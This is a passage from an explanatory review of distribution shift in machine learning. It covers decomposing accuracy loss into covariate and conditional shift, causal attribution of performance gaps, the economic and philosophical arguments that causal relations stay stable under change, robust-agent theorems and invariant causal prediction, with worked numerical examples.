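| Under 50 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 50 and over | 20% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 30% |

For both groups, P·Q/(P+Q) is 0.8 × 0.2 / 1 = 0.16, so S is an even mix of the two. The overall error rises from 12% to 26%. On the even mix, the error is 15% with the old environment's error rates and 20% with the new one's. The 14-point rise therefore consists of 3 points for harder familiar inputs (12% to 15%), 5 for the changed relation (15% to 20%) and 6 for newer inputs (20% to 26%).

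The figure of 5 points depends on the choice of S. The changed relation would account for 2 points on the old environment's mix of ages and 8 on the new environment's. The data don't determine which mix to use, so a claim that a third of a loss is due to conditional shift applies only to a particular mix of inputs. Cai and colleagues tried other definitions of a shared distribution and found that their qualitative conclusions changed little.

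S can't be tabulated when there are dozens of inputs, but the analyst can reproduce it by weighting records with the classifier that tells the environments apart. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of records from each environment, the analyst weights each old record by the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new record by the probability that it is old. In the example, a person aged 50 or over has an 80% chance of coming from the new environment. Old records therefore get a weight of 0.8 for people in that group and 0.2 for younger people, which turns the old environment's 20/80 split into the even mix of S.

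Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts they had partly constructed, so they knew roughly what it should find. The first three rows below are for a model that uses American census data to predict whether a person has a job. The last two are for neural networks that classify land use from satellite images. These networks were trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. The figures show accuracy lost, in percentage points.

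| Shift | Harder familiar inputs | Changed relation | Newer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people up to 25, to everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people up to 25, to everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images, ordinary network | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, network trained to make the periods look alike | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

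In each census case, the split helped identify a repair that worked. People in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment, so leaving it out creates a conditional shift. When Cai and colleagues added education and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%. For the model trained only on young people, they collected records from all ages, which raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. Where young people were only overrepresented, less familiar inputs still caused most of the loss, but the loss from harder familiar inputs had grown from 0.2 to 2.0 points. They therefore reweighted the existing records, which raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

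The satellite rows show why domain-adversarial training barely reduced the second network's total loss. The method is meant to protect against shift by making the features the network computes from old and new images indistinguishable. It cut the covariate losses from 7.4 points to 1.7, but the same features now corresponded to different land uses in the two periods, which offset most of that gain.

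In the row for people up to 25, the environments overlap only in part, so the shared distribution contains nobody over 25. The 0.0 in that row means only that the relation is the same for young people. If older people's chances of employment had also changed, the resulting loss would have appeared under newer inputs. If the environments do not overlap at all, S does not exist and the decomposition is undefined. The method also handles only two environments at a time, and it works only with metrics that average over individual cases, which excludes F1.

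### How often the relation itself changes

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this decomposition on a large scale. Its benchmark, WhyShift, uses American census records and traffic data. The tasks include predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, has public health insurance or has moved house, and whether a road accident is severe. The researchers trained models on data from one place or year and tested them on data from others.

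Accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points in 169 pairs of environments, and Liu and colleagues attribute about 80% of these drops mainly to conditional shift. They also report that conditional shift made up more than half of the loss in 87.2% of the pairs and more than 60% of it in 70.2%, so its share was between 50% and 60% in about one pair in six. In a 2025 revision with 172 pairs and eight datasets, conditional shift was again the most common kind.

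These percentages cover only pairs with large performance drops. If conditional shifts do more damage than covariate shifts, they will be rarer among all pairs than among these. Nearly all the pairs also compare places rather than times. In the one natural comparison over time that Liu and colleagues describe in detail, New York in 2010 and 2017, the drop was smaller and conditional shift caused only 13% of it.

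The finding matters for a rule known as accuracy on the line. Researchers had found, notably with image classifiers, that models' accuracy in a new environment rises linearly with their accuracy in the old one. If the rule holds, a developer can pick the model that does best on the old data and expect it to do best on the new data too. Liu and colleagues checked the rule with 22 learning algorithms, each in 200 configurations. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in new accuracy that a linear fit on old accuracy explains.

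| Task and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to conditional shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Long taxi ride, New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe accident, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
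| Public insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly young to mostly older Californians (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The rule works best in the last two rows, where covariate shift dominates. In the other rows, a developer who chose a model by its old accuracy could easily choose badly, and Liu and colleagues found that the ranking of the algorithms varied from shift to shift. Namkoong concludes in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* that old and new accuracy are correlated only when covariate shift dominates. This is a little too strong, because the taxi shift is entirely conditional, yet its R² of 0.51 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. A smaller share of the accident shift is conditional, but old and new accuracy are almost uncorrelated there.

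*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), by Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, reports a linear trend between old and new accuracy across 15 tasks and 19 types of model, with a correlation of 0.81, which seems to contradict WhyShift. Old accuracy and the amount of label shift together account for 99% of the variation in new accuracy. But a correlation across tasks can arise because some tasks are easier than others in every environment. The WhyShift figures are more relevant to a developer who wants to rank models on a single task. TableShift's finding about label shift also fits WhyShift's emphasis on conditional shift, since a label shift generally changes P(Y|X).

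The 80% may include cases in which the causes of an outcome worked as before and only an unrecorded variable changed, as with the dusty workplaces. Such a change is enough to shift P(Y|X), which depends on which inputs the developer recorded. In the Maryland case, the same people show a large conditional shift or a small one depending on whether the table has a column for education.

Liu and colleagues found a similar variable in real survey data. They searched for the groups in which income predictions from models fitted to California and to Puerto Rico differed most, and found college graduates in fields such as management, business and education. Those jobs depend on communication, and most Puerto Ricans speak mainly Spanish. Adding a column for English proficiency from the Census Bureau's survey reduced the loss of accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same column brought no significant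 improvement in South Dakota. They also tested adding 250 records from Puerto Rico, and records from the groups where the predictions differed most helped more than records chosen at random.

Unrecorded variables are also the usual explanation for why tabular data differ from images in this respect. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives this explanation when introducing a test on 7,650 shifts between places. It argues that covariate shift prevails in images because people everywhere label a given picture similarly, while tables lack variables that matter and whose distribution varies. The argument is plausible for photographs of everyday objects but weaker for medical images, where experts can disagree about what they see.

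### Tracing a loss to particular mechanisms

A split into two parts is often too coarse to guide a repair. If sicker patients, a new scanner and a new treatment guideline arrive together, the hospital needs to know how much each contributed. Zhang and colleagues use a causal graph to separate these contributions. They assume that the graph is correct, that every variable in it is recorded, and that each mechanism can change independently of the others.

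In the smoking example, an analyst can form hybrid environments by taking some of the three mechanisms from the new environment and the rest from the old, which gives eight combinations. No records exist from the hybrids, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the model's loss in each one by reweighting old records. They get the weights from classifiers, much as Cai and colleagues do, but fit separate classifiers for each mechanism. This requires that everything a mechanism produces in the new environment also occurs in the old one, because otherwise there are no matching old records to reweight.

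The effect of swapping in one mechanism depends on which others have already changed. In the two-age example, giving the old environment the new ages raises the error by 6 points, from 12% to 18%. If the relation between age and error has already changed, the same swap raises it by 12 points, from 14% to 26%. Zhang and colleagues resolve this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It averages a mechanism's effect over all the orders in which the mechanisms could change:

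- ages: ½ · 6 + ½ · 12 = 9 points
- relation: ½ · 8 + ½ · 2 = 5 points

The contributions always add up to the total, which is 14 here, and a mechanism that did not change contributes zero. The figures match the earlier decomposition only because S happens to lie exactly halfway between the two environments in this example.

The graph is indispensable to this calculation, as Zhang and colleagues show with a model that predicts Y as φX. In one world, Y causes X:

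Y = μ + noise, X = Y + noise

In another, X causes Y:

X = μ + noise, Y = X + noise

Each noise term has a mean of zero and a variance of 1. If the mean μ changes from μ₁ to μ₂, the average squared error changes by (1 − φ)² · (μ₂² − μ₁²), whether Y causes X or X causes Y. With φ = 0.5, moving μ from 0 to 2 raises the error by 1. But the whole rise comes from a change in the mechanism for Y if Y is the cause, and in the mechanism for X if X is the cause. For example, the error could rise because patients have become sicker, where Y is the severity of an illness and X is a symptom, or because people have been outdoors more, where X is exposure to the sun and Y is skin damage.

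Splitting the loss into covariate and conditional parts would not show which graph is correct. When Y is the cause, the change in μ also alters P(Y|X), so an analyst would find a conditional shift and might look for a change in how symptoms arise, even though there was none. The full records contain a hint that the loss figures lack, because P(X|Y) is stable if Y is the cause and P(Y|X) is stable if X is the cause. An analyst willing to assume that only one mechanism had changed could use this to choose between the graphs. Nobody could make that assumption in cases such as the San Francisco arthritis model, where patients, drugs, visits and software all differed.

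Zhang and colleagues confirmed that their method gives the right attributions on three datasets with known shifts, then applied it to a model that predicts death in intensive care. They trained the model on data from four hospitals in the American Midwest, after removing many older patients, and tested it on only 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, worsened by 0.0366. The method attributed 29.5% of this to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data reduced the loss by 36.6%, and worked better than retraining on the 250 Southern patients or on both groups together.

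So the method detected a shift that its designers had introduced. The other 70% of the loss is harder to assess, since no one knows the true contributions and the graph came from an algorithm that infers causes from data. In a second test, on tumour detection in tissue images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the lost accuracy to changes in the images and little to changes in the relation between image and label, as expected from the argument about pictures and tables.

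Medical images don't always follow it. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) extended the method to networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain MRI scans. They used scans of 53 patients from four centres, with outlines by seven annotators. In one experiment, they trained a network on one annotator's outlines and tested it against the others'. In another, they trained on three centres and tested on the fourth. They measured the drop in the Dice score, which runs from 0% for no overlap between two outlines to 100% for a perfect match.

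| What changed | Loss attributed to annotation | Loss attributed to image acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| Centre | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |

On average, the larger share went to the right mechanism both times. Gordaliza and colleagues infer that a hospital should standardise its annotations when the annotators differ and harmonise its scanners when the centres differ. The averages support this, but each is smaller than its spread, so the result could easily be reversed for a single pair of annotators or centres. If only the annotator had changed, the attribution to image acquisition should have been zero, not 1.6%. They suggest that the annotators may have labelled different subsets of cases, which would make the 1.6% a real effect, but it could equally be estimation error. Gordaliza and colleagues recommend tests on synthetic data, where the true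 contributions are known.

### Estimating a loss before the outcomes arrive

Every method since the detection tests requires outcomes from the new environment, and these often come late. A lender may wait months to learn who defaults, and in the music service simulation the outcomes took 37 days. Until the outcomes arrive, engineers have to estimate the model's performance from the inputs, and the estimate depends on what they believe caused the shift.

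Leest and colleagues simulated a fall in recorded listening with two different causes. In the first case, users really were listening less. In the second, a failed join had replaced the activity figures of a random half of users with zeros. Importance weighting did well in the first case and badly in the second, while optimal transport did the opposite.

This happens because the estimators hold different things fixed. Importance weighting assumes that the relation between recorded activity and leaving has not changed. After a failed join, many keen listeners show zero activity, but the method gives more weight to old users with zero activity, most of whom had truly lost interest. Optimal transport pairs each new record with an old one so that the inputs move as little as possible in total, and carries over the old outcome. This is correct when only the recording has changed, but it misses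 the extra departures when people really do listen less. When Leest and colleagues combined the two changes, importance weighting was off by 0.11 and optimal transport by 0.36, while assuming that performance had not changed was off by only 0.06.

Leest and colleagues use information from outside the data table. Modern pipelines can log whether a join succeeded, how old a stored summary is, and which version of the software computed a value. With these logs, Leest and colleagues reproduce a pipeline fault in old records whose outcomes are known. They then reweight those records to match the current population, using only columns or rows that the fault did not affect, and score the model on the reweighted records.

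The combined method was tested on twelve TableShift datasets and three others, with faults added to populations that already differed. When values were missing from the TableShift data, its average error in the estimated F1 was 0.026, compared with 0.040 for importance weighting, 0.122 for optimal transport and 0.048 for assuming no change. The combined method was usually the most accurate, but for loan defaults with missing values, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of F1.

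Reproducing the population also affected which repair looked worthwhile. In week 9 of the simulated music service, correcting the currency units in the payment data was by far the most valuable repair. It appeared slightly harmful when tested on the old population but ranked first when tested on the reweighted one. Even then, the method underestimated its benefit.

These results assume that the engineers have correctly identified the faults. Leest and colleagues partly relaxed this assumption by introducing four faults at once and revealing only some of them, and the estimates improved with each fault revealed. They did not test what happens when engineers identify the wrong fault, and all the faults were simulated.

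Pipeline logs also can't reveal a change in people that the recorded inputs don't reflect. In week 8 of the simulation, the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled and the model's performance fell sharply. The added faults did not cause this, and Leest and colleagues could not establish what did. The estimate did not show the fall, so an engineer who relied on it would have found out more than a month later, when the outcomes came in.

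## The argument that causal relationships survive change

Engineers can measure a shift only after it has begun, and a model that kept working through the change would avoid this delay. Proponents of causal models argue that causal relationships tend to hold when conditions change, while other statistical relationships tend to fail. Economists made a version of this argument decades before it reached machine learning.

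### From autonomy to independent mechanisms

In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), the economist Trygve Haavelmo describes testing a car's speed on a flat, dry road. The tests could give a very accurate relation between the pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed. A driver could rely on that relation, but it might fail if any working part of the car changed. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold, because they describe some parts of the mechanism regardless of what happens in the others. Haavelmo called relations like these laws autonomous, a term he took from his colleague Ragnar Frisch.

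Haavelmo made this precise by considering all the structures an economy might plausibly have. The more of them a relation holds in, the more autonomous it is. He then imagined replacing one equation in a system and leaving the rest as they were, which is now called an intervention. A relation derived from several equations can fail when one of them is replaced, and it is never more autonomous than the equations it comes from. In the smoking example, the chance that a person with weight loss has cancer is derived from several mechanisms, and it changed in every row of the table.

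Haavelmo also recognised that an equation's form does not show whether it is autonomous. Two equations can have the same form, yet only one may survive a change in interest-rate policy. He called the search for autonomous relations an art that takes intuition and factual knowledge. He also distinguished a relation's autonomy, which concerns the changes that could happen, from its persistence, which depends on the changes that actually happen.

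In 1976 Robert Lucas made a similar argument against the models economists used to forecast the effects of policy. People base their decisions partly on the policy they expect, so a new policy changes how they decide, which in turn changes the relationships economists estimated from past data. The standard example is the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. If a government tries to exploit it by raising inflation, workers and firms may come to expect higher prices, and unemployment may not stay down. Economists have tested how large such effects are.

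Philosophers came to invariance by asking what makes something a cause. Some had defined a cause as a means by which a free agent could bring about an effect, but this made causation depend on agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains how interventions replaced free actions in the definition. An intervention on X is a change that affects Y, if at all, only through X. A person, a virus or the weather can bring it about. Woodward's *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) argues that a relation between X and Y explains Y only if it would still hold under some such interventions. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because pushing the needle down would not bring one.

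Woodward's condition is modest, because a relation can meet it by surviving some interventions even if it fails under others. In Haavelmo's example, pressing the throttle makes the car go faster, so the relation is causal, but it has very little autonomy. Even if X causes Y, the relation between them may not survive a change elsewhere in the system.

Machine-learning researchers therefore rely on a further assumption, the principle of independent mechanisms. Christiansen (2020), in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Hidden Variables*, explains it with a single cause and effect. The process that generates the cause carries no information about the process that turns the cause into the effect, so replacing one should leave the other unchanged. For example, if a tax reduces the number of smokers, tobacco should harm the remaining smokers as much as before. Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022),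 in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, describe the related hypothesis of sparse mechanism shift, that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms.

### The argument and its proof

Together, these ideas give an argument for causal predictors with four premises:

1. The data come from separable mechanisms, so that one can change while the others stay the same.
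2. A change in conditions alters only a few of them.
3. The outcome's own mechanism is not among those few.
4. The model receives all the direct causes of the outcome, correctly recorded.

If all four hold, the probability of the outcome given its causes is the same before and after the change, and a causal predictor stays correct.

A stronger result holds if the inputs can change in any way and by any amount. Suppose that

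Y = f(C) + N

where C stands for the direct causes of Y, and N is noise with mean zero and variance σ² that is independent of C. The causal predictor f(C) misses Y by exactly N, so its mean squared error is σ² whatever happens to the inputs.

Now take any other predictor g, which may use all the inputs. For some combination of input values x, its prediction g(x) differs from f(x). Imagine an intervention that fixes every input at x. Inputs that used to respond to the outcome no longer do, so they carry no information about N, and the error of g is

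σ² + [g(x) − f(x)]²

This is more than σ², so every other predictor has a higher worst-case risk (the largest expected error over all the environments that such interventions can produce).

Nastl and Hardt (2024) present this kind of result as background to a set of benchmarks in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* The result requires that the inputs include every direct cause of the outcome and that the new environment differ from the old one only through interventions on the inputs. They accept the theory but question how often real data meet these conditions. They also point out that under mild interventions, another predictor can have a much smaller error than the causal one.

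### A worked example

Suppose X₁ is exposure to a toxin, Y is the damage it does, and X₂ is a symptom score:

- Y = X₁ + N₁
- X₂ = Y + N₂

Both noise terms are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal predictor is X₁, and its mean squared error is the variance of N₁, which is 1. The best predictor from both inputs is their average, (X₁ + X₂)/2, because they are equally noisy estimates of Y. Its error is (N₁ − N₂)/2, so its mean squared error is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5.

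The table shows what happens to each predictor if nobody refits it after a change.

| Change | Possible source | Error of causal predictor | Error of all-feature predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean exposure X₁ moves | Population: the clinic takes on workers from a dustier trade | 1 | 0.5 |
| Symptom score X₂ moves by d | Policy: doctors relieve the symptom earlier. Or a sensor or tooling change alters the recorded score | 1 | 0.5 + d²/4 |
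| Damage Y moves by c at every level of exposure | Policy: a preventive drug | 1 + c² | 0.5 + c²/4 |
| Recorded exposure X₁ is off by b | Sensor or tooling: a badly calibrated meter, or a wrong unit conversion | 1 + b² | 0.5 + b²/4 |

The causal predictor does better than the all-feature predictor only when the symptom score shifts, and then only if d is greater than √2, or about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the noise. It does worse when the drug is introduced because it ignores the symptoms. The drug lowers the damage, which lowers the symptom score, so the all-feature predictor's output reflects half of the change in damage. The causal predictor also does worse when the meter is wrong, because the all-feature predictor gives the faulty reading only half as much weight.

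When a policy changes only how people record the outcome, neither predictor's inputs reflect the change. If a payment rule adds c to the recorded damage but patients are no sicker, the symptoms don't change, and the errors are 1 + c² and 0.5 + c². The new sepsis codes were at least partly a change of this kind.

The more a model gains from using an effect of the outcome, such as the symptom, the smaller the offset that erases the gain. The threshold is √2 only when N₂ has variance 1. If the variance is v, the best all-feature predictor has an error of v/(1 + v) before the shift, and the causal predictor has the lower error once d exceeds √(1 + v). With a precise symptom score (v = 0.1), the all-feature error is only 0.09, but an offset of 1.05 erases the advantage. With a noisy score (v = 8), the error is 0.89 and the advantage lasts until the offset reaches 3.

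The symptom score still tracks the damage after an offset, but other changes can break this link, as when software starts entering the same default value a for every patient. The all-feature predictor's error then becomes 1 plus a quarter of the average of (X₁ − a)². This is never below 1, so the causal predictor does at least as well whenever the link breaks completely. The worst-case proof depends on interventions of this kind.

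If the offset has a known limit, a compromise does better than either predictor. Let the model put weight w on the symptom score and 1 − w on exposure. Its error is

(1 − w)² + w²(1 + d²)

If d can be at most D, the weight that minimises the worst-case error is 1/(2 + D²), and that error is (1 + D²)/(2 + D²). For D = √2, the weight is 1/4 and the worst-case error is 0.75, compared with 1 for both the causal predictor and the plain average. The best weight approaches zero only as D grows without limit, so anyone who can bound the change has a reason to keep some weight on the symptoms, even when planning for the worst case.

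### Whether mechanisms are separable

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has long disputed the premise that causal mechanisms can be changed separately. One of her examples is a carburettor, in which the shape of a single chamber affects several causal relations. An engineer who reshapes the chamber to alter one relation alters the others too. Cartwright doesn't regard such cases as rare exceptions, because giving each relation its own part would waste space and material.

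Her broader objection, in *The Dappled World* (1999), is that regular behaviour usually depends on what she calls a nomological machine, a stable arrangement of parts shielded from interference. A causal regularity holds while the arrangement lasts, and nothing guarantees it elsewhere. For example, a sepsis alert may bring forward treatment on a ward where nurses are free to respond, and have no effect on an understaffed one. The effect on the first ward is causal, but a model that applied it to the second would be wrong.

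*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) raises a similar problem for artificial agents that learn how their surroundings work. Even a subtle change in policy or in the state of the environment can alter the causal relations an agent observes. For instance, pushing a door opens it unless it is locked. The paper proposes learning several causal graphs, together with the hidden states that switch between them. In tests on synthetic tasks and a robot arm, the method generalised to new contexts. Including the lock in the model preserves the idea of stable mechanisms, but the agent has to discover the lock first. A developer with a fixed table of hospital records may have no column for the hidden state that matters.

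Haavelmo anticipated this kind of reply. He wrote that any system of relations may have a more basic system with greater autonomy behind it, and that autonomy is therefore always relative. He recommended looking for relations that are autonomous with respect to the changes most likely to occur.

Proponents can therefore accept Cartwright's point about scope and make a comparative claim instead. In the worked example, the relation between Y and X₁ depends only on the mechanism for Y, while the relation between Y and both inputs also depends on the mechanism for X₂. A change to the mechanism for Y generally disturbs both relations, but a change to the mechanism for X₂ disturbs only the second. More kinds of change can therefore disturb the all-feature predictor, but the amount of damage each change does also matters. In the table, a preventive drug disturbs both predictors and does four times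 as much damage to the causal one.

### Whether a change touches few mechanisms

The worst-case proof allows every input's mechanism to change at once, so it doesn't need the premise that changes are sparse. The premise matters because it makes the outcome's mechanism more likely to stay the same. If 2 of 20 mechanisms changed at random, the outcome's would be unchanged nine times out of ten.

Sparse changes would also make models easier to repair, since engineers would need to relearn only the mechanisms that had changed. Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues (2020) studied this in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, using two variables, one of which causes the other. When an intervention changed the cause, a model with the correct causal direction adapted much faster than one with the direction reversed.

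Real changes are often not sparse, as in the arthritis model's move between San Francisco hospitals. The hypothesis may still hold in a finer causal description, where a single event such as a pandemic could appear as one altered mechanism with many consequences. But this helps only developers whose data include the variables in that description.

Changes are not random either, because governments and hospitals usually adopt a policy to alter an outcome they care about, such as deaths from heart disease. If developers want to predict that same outcome, the mechanism that produces it is more likely than most to change.

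Some shifts make a causal predictor inaccurate without altering any mechanism. Suppose the lung cancer model moves from the general population to a clinic that sees only people who are losing weight. Smoking causes cancer and cancer causes weight loss exactly as before. But 57% of the smokers at the clinic have cancer, and the causal predictor still gives them a 10% risk. The all-feature predictor gives the right figure because it takes weight loss into account. This exception matters because changes in who enters the data are among the most common population changes.

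### Whether the outcome's mechanism stays the same

Some evidence from earlier cases counts against this premise, notably the decline in heart disease in England that statins did not explain and the conditional shifts in American census and traffic data.

Neither finding proves that the outcome's mechanism changed, because an unrecorded cause may have changed instead, as when the dusty workplaces closed. A proponent can always explain an apparent change in the mechanism this way. That explanation preserves the premise that the mechanism stays the same, but it casts doubt on the premise that the data contain all the causes. A developer who has no data on dust will get wrong predictions in either case.

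The same problem is worse for predictions about people, because they may respond to the policy itself. This is the Lucas critique. A bank might find that late bill payments cause loan defaults, through the fees they incur. If it then offers relief to borrowers who are late, some who could have paid on time may decide to pay late, so the bank's own rule changes the relation between late payment and default. Some economists responded to Lucas by modelling how people form expectations and make decisions, hoping these processes would outlast a change in policy. This is Haavelmo's search for a more basic system, and it can succeed, but it requires a theory of behaviour as well as a list of causes.

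### Whether the model receives all the causes, correctly recorded

A missing cause does most harm when it is a hidden confounder. Suppose an unrecorded variable U raises both exposure and damage:

- X₁ = U + N₀
- Y = X₁ + U + N₁

Let U and the noise terms be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A regression of Y on X₁ now gives 1.5·X₁ instead of X₁, because high exposure is also a sign of high U. This fits the original environment well, with an error of 1.5. If a new rule then raises exposure by a without changing U, the error becomes 1.5 + a²/4. In the earlier example, changing the exposure did not increase either predictor's error.

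The relation Y = X₁ plus noise holds in every such environment, always with an error of 2. Ordinary fitting won't find it, because it fits the original data worse. So a developer can choose only true causes as inputs and still get a model that fails when those causes change. Some algorithms try to avoid this by searching for a relation that stays constant across environments.

Faulty recording breaks the premise in a different way, as the Boston hospital's change of software did. The proof covers interventions on the causes themselves, whose effects carry through to the outcome. A faulty meter changes the reading but not the damage, so the proof doesn't cover it. The last row of the worked example shows that relying on causes alone can even make predictions worse, because the model has no other input to dilute the error.

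### What a robust agent must have learned

The argument so far is that causal knowledge is enough for robustness under certain conditions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask whether it is also necessary, since an agent might instead rely on the many other regularities that neural networks can exploit. They prove that an agent that adapts well enough to a large set of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment.

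An agent here is anything that uses observations to make a decision in pursuit of a goal, including a model that predicts an outcome. Its regret is how far its expected performance falls short of that of the best possible policy for the same environment. The shifts are local interventions, each of which changes a variable based only on that variable's own value. For example, an intervention might fix the value, add a constant to it or turn yes into no. The agent also has to handle random mixtures of these interventions. It receives a description of each shift but can't retrain.

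For almost all decision tasks that meet the assumptions, if an agent has no regret under any of these shifts, an observer could work out the entire causal model of everything that influences the agent's goal, including both the arrows and the probabilities, from the agent's decisions. If the agent has a small regret, the observer can recover an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may lack some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the reverse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

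*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives an example of how the recovery works. An agent guesses whether A is 0 or 1 and scores a point if it is right. An experimenter sets another variable, B, to 0, which makes A equal to 0 with probability 0.7, so the agent guesses 0. The experimenter then considers setting B to 0 with probability q and forcing A to 1 the rest of the time. The chance that A is 0 is now 0.7q, and the best guess switches to 1 when this falls below one half, at q = 5/7. An observer who knows only where the agent switched can calculate that the original probability was 0.5 ÷ (5/7) = 0.7.

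When B is set to 1, A equals 1 with probability 0.9, and the same method gives a switch at q = 5/9. Since the two probabilities differ, B must affect A. The observer can then ask what affects B. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* describes the intuition as an induction in which the agent, to control the result despite disturbances, must know how the direct causes of its goal work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on.

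The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The agent must be robust to local interventions on every variable in the environment, including variables it can't observe. Its decision must not affect the environment, which suits a forecast that nobody acts on but not a treatment. The best policy must also depend on the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan point out that if one policy were best under every shift, the agent could be robust without learning any causal model. Richens and Everitt add that interventions don't naturally represent some shifts, such as the selection into the data at the weight-loss clinic. They expect that agents robust to fewer shifts will have learned less of the causal model.

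The theorem does not support causal predictors, though it is easy to misread that way. In the worked example, an agent that knew the symptom score had moved by d would subtract d and keep using both inputs. It could correct for the drug or the faulty meter in the same way, so its error would be 0.5 in every row of the table, while the causal predictor's is always at least 1. The agent needs the causal model to decide which correction to make, but it has no reason to discard the symptoms. The difficulty is knowing which shift has occurred and how large it is. The music service's engineers could determine this for some faults but not for others.

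Even so, the result implies a limit on training with data from one environment. Richens and Everitt consider a model that predicts a label from a feature and has to adapt to shifts in either one. To do so, it must have learned whether the label causes the feature or the reverse. Records from one environment generally aren't enough to determine this, however many there are, so without further assumptions or data from other environments, no training method can guarantee low regret under all such shifts.

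Later work has relaxed several of the assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot that handles tools in a factory. This extension brings the theorem closer to covering medical models that guide treatment.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that face new goals in the same environment, and proves that an agent that can achieve goals with many steps must have learned to predict the results of its actions. For example, suppose an agent can achieve goals of up to 101 steps at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. If an action has a 50% chance of producing some result, the agent's choices reveal this chance to within about 7.5 percentage points. Agents that pursue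 only immediate results need not have learned this. Adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals, because the agent must also know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

These guarantees apply to an agent that does well on every goal in a set. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only good average performance, allows the agent to choose at random, and extends the approach to agents that see only part of their surroundings. Agents with this partial view must keep a memory that separates situations with different futures, though an observer may be unable to recover exactly how the environment works. Even when an agent sees everything, its choices reveal what would happen after an action but not, in general, what would have happened to the same individual after a different one.

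All these theorems concern the information contained in an agent's behaviour, and they don't show that engineers should build an explicit causal graph into a model. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models trained on matched data, with and without such a graph. When the models could observe the whole environment, the graph had no direct effect on the error in new conditions. It helped when they could observe only part of the environment and when the layout changed. It made no difference when only the agents' policies changed.

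*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) presents a broader theorem, that any algorithm guaranteed to generalise to new environments must encode causal structure. But the proof assumes that a feature whose relation to the outcome never changes must be a cause, and the worked example is a counterexample. If environments differ only in average exposure, the relation between the damage and the two inputs is the same in all of them, and the all-feature predictor's error stays at 0.5, even though the symptom score causes nothing.

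## Learning stable predictors from several environments

In the toxin example, a developer who knows that exposure causes the damage and that the damage causes the symptom can leave the symptom out of the predictor. Developers often don't know this, and they generally can't learn it from records of one environment. They might learn it from records of several environments, because a relation that held in all of them may also hold in the next one. But non-causal relations can also hold in all of them, as the relation between damage, exposure and symptoms did when only average exposure changed.

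### Testing every subset of the inputs

Invariant causal prediction deals with this problem by looking at every relation that held. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, describe two versions. The faster one works as follows:

1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, pool the environments and fit a regression of the outcome on that subset.
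2. Test whether the regression's errors have the same mean and the same variance in every environment. If not, reject the subset.
3. Return the inputs that appear in every accepted subset.

The table applies these steps to the toxin example, with two environments and enough data for the tests to make no mistakes.

| What differs between the environments | Accepted subsets | Output |
|---|---|---|
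| Nothing | All four | Nothing |
| Mean exposure | {exposure}, {exposure, symptom} | Exposure |
| Offset in the symptom score | { }, {exposure} | Nothing |
| Mean exposure and symptom offset, by unrelated amounts | {exposure} | Exposure |
| Damage at every level of exposure | None | Nothing |

When mean exposure changes, two subsets pass, and the method drops the symptom score because only one of them contains it. When only the symptom score changes, the damage has the same distribution in both environments, so the empty subset passes. That subset contains no inputs, so the method returns none.

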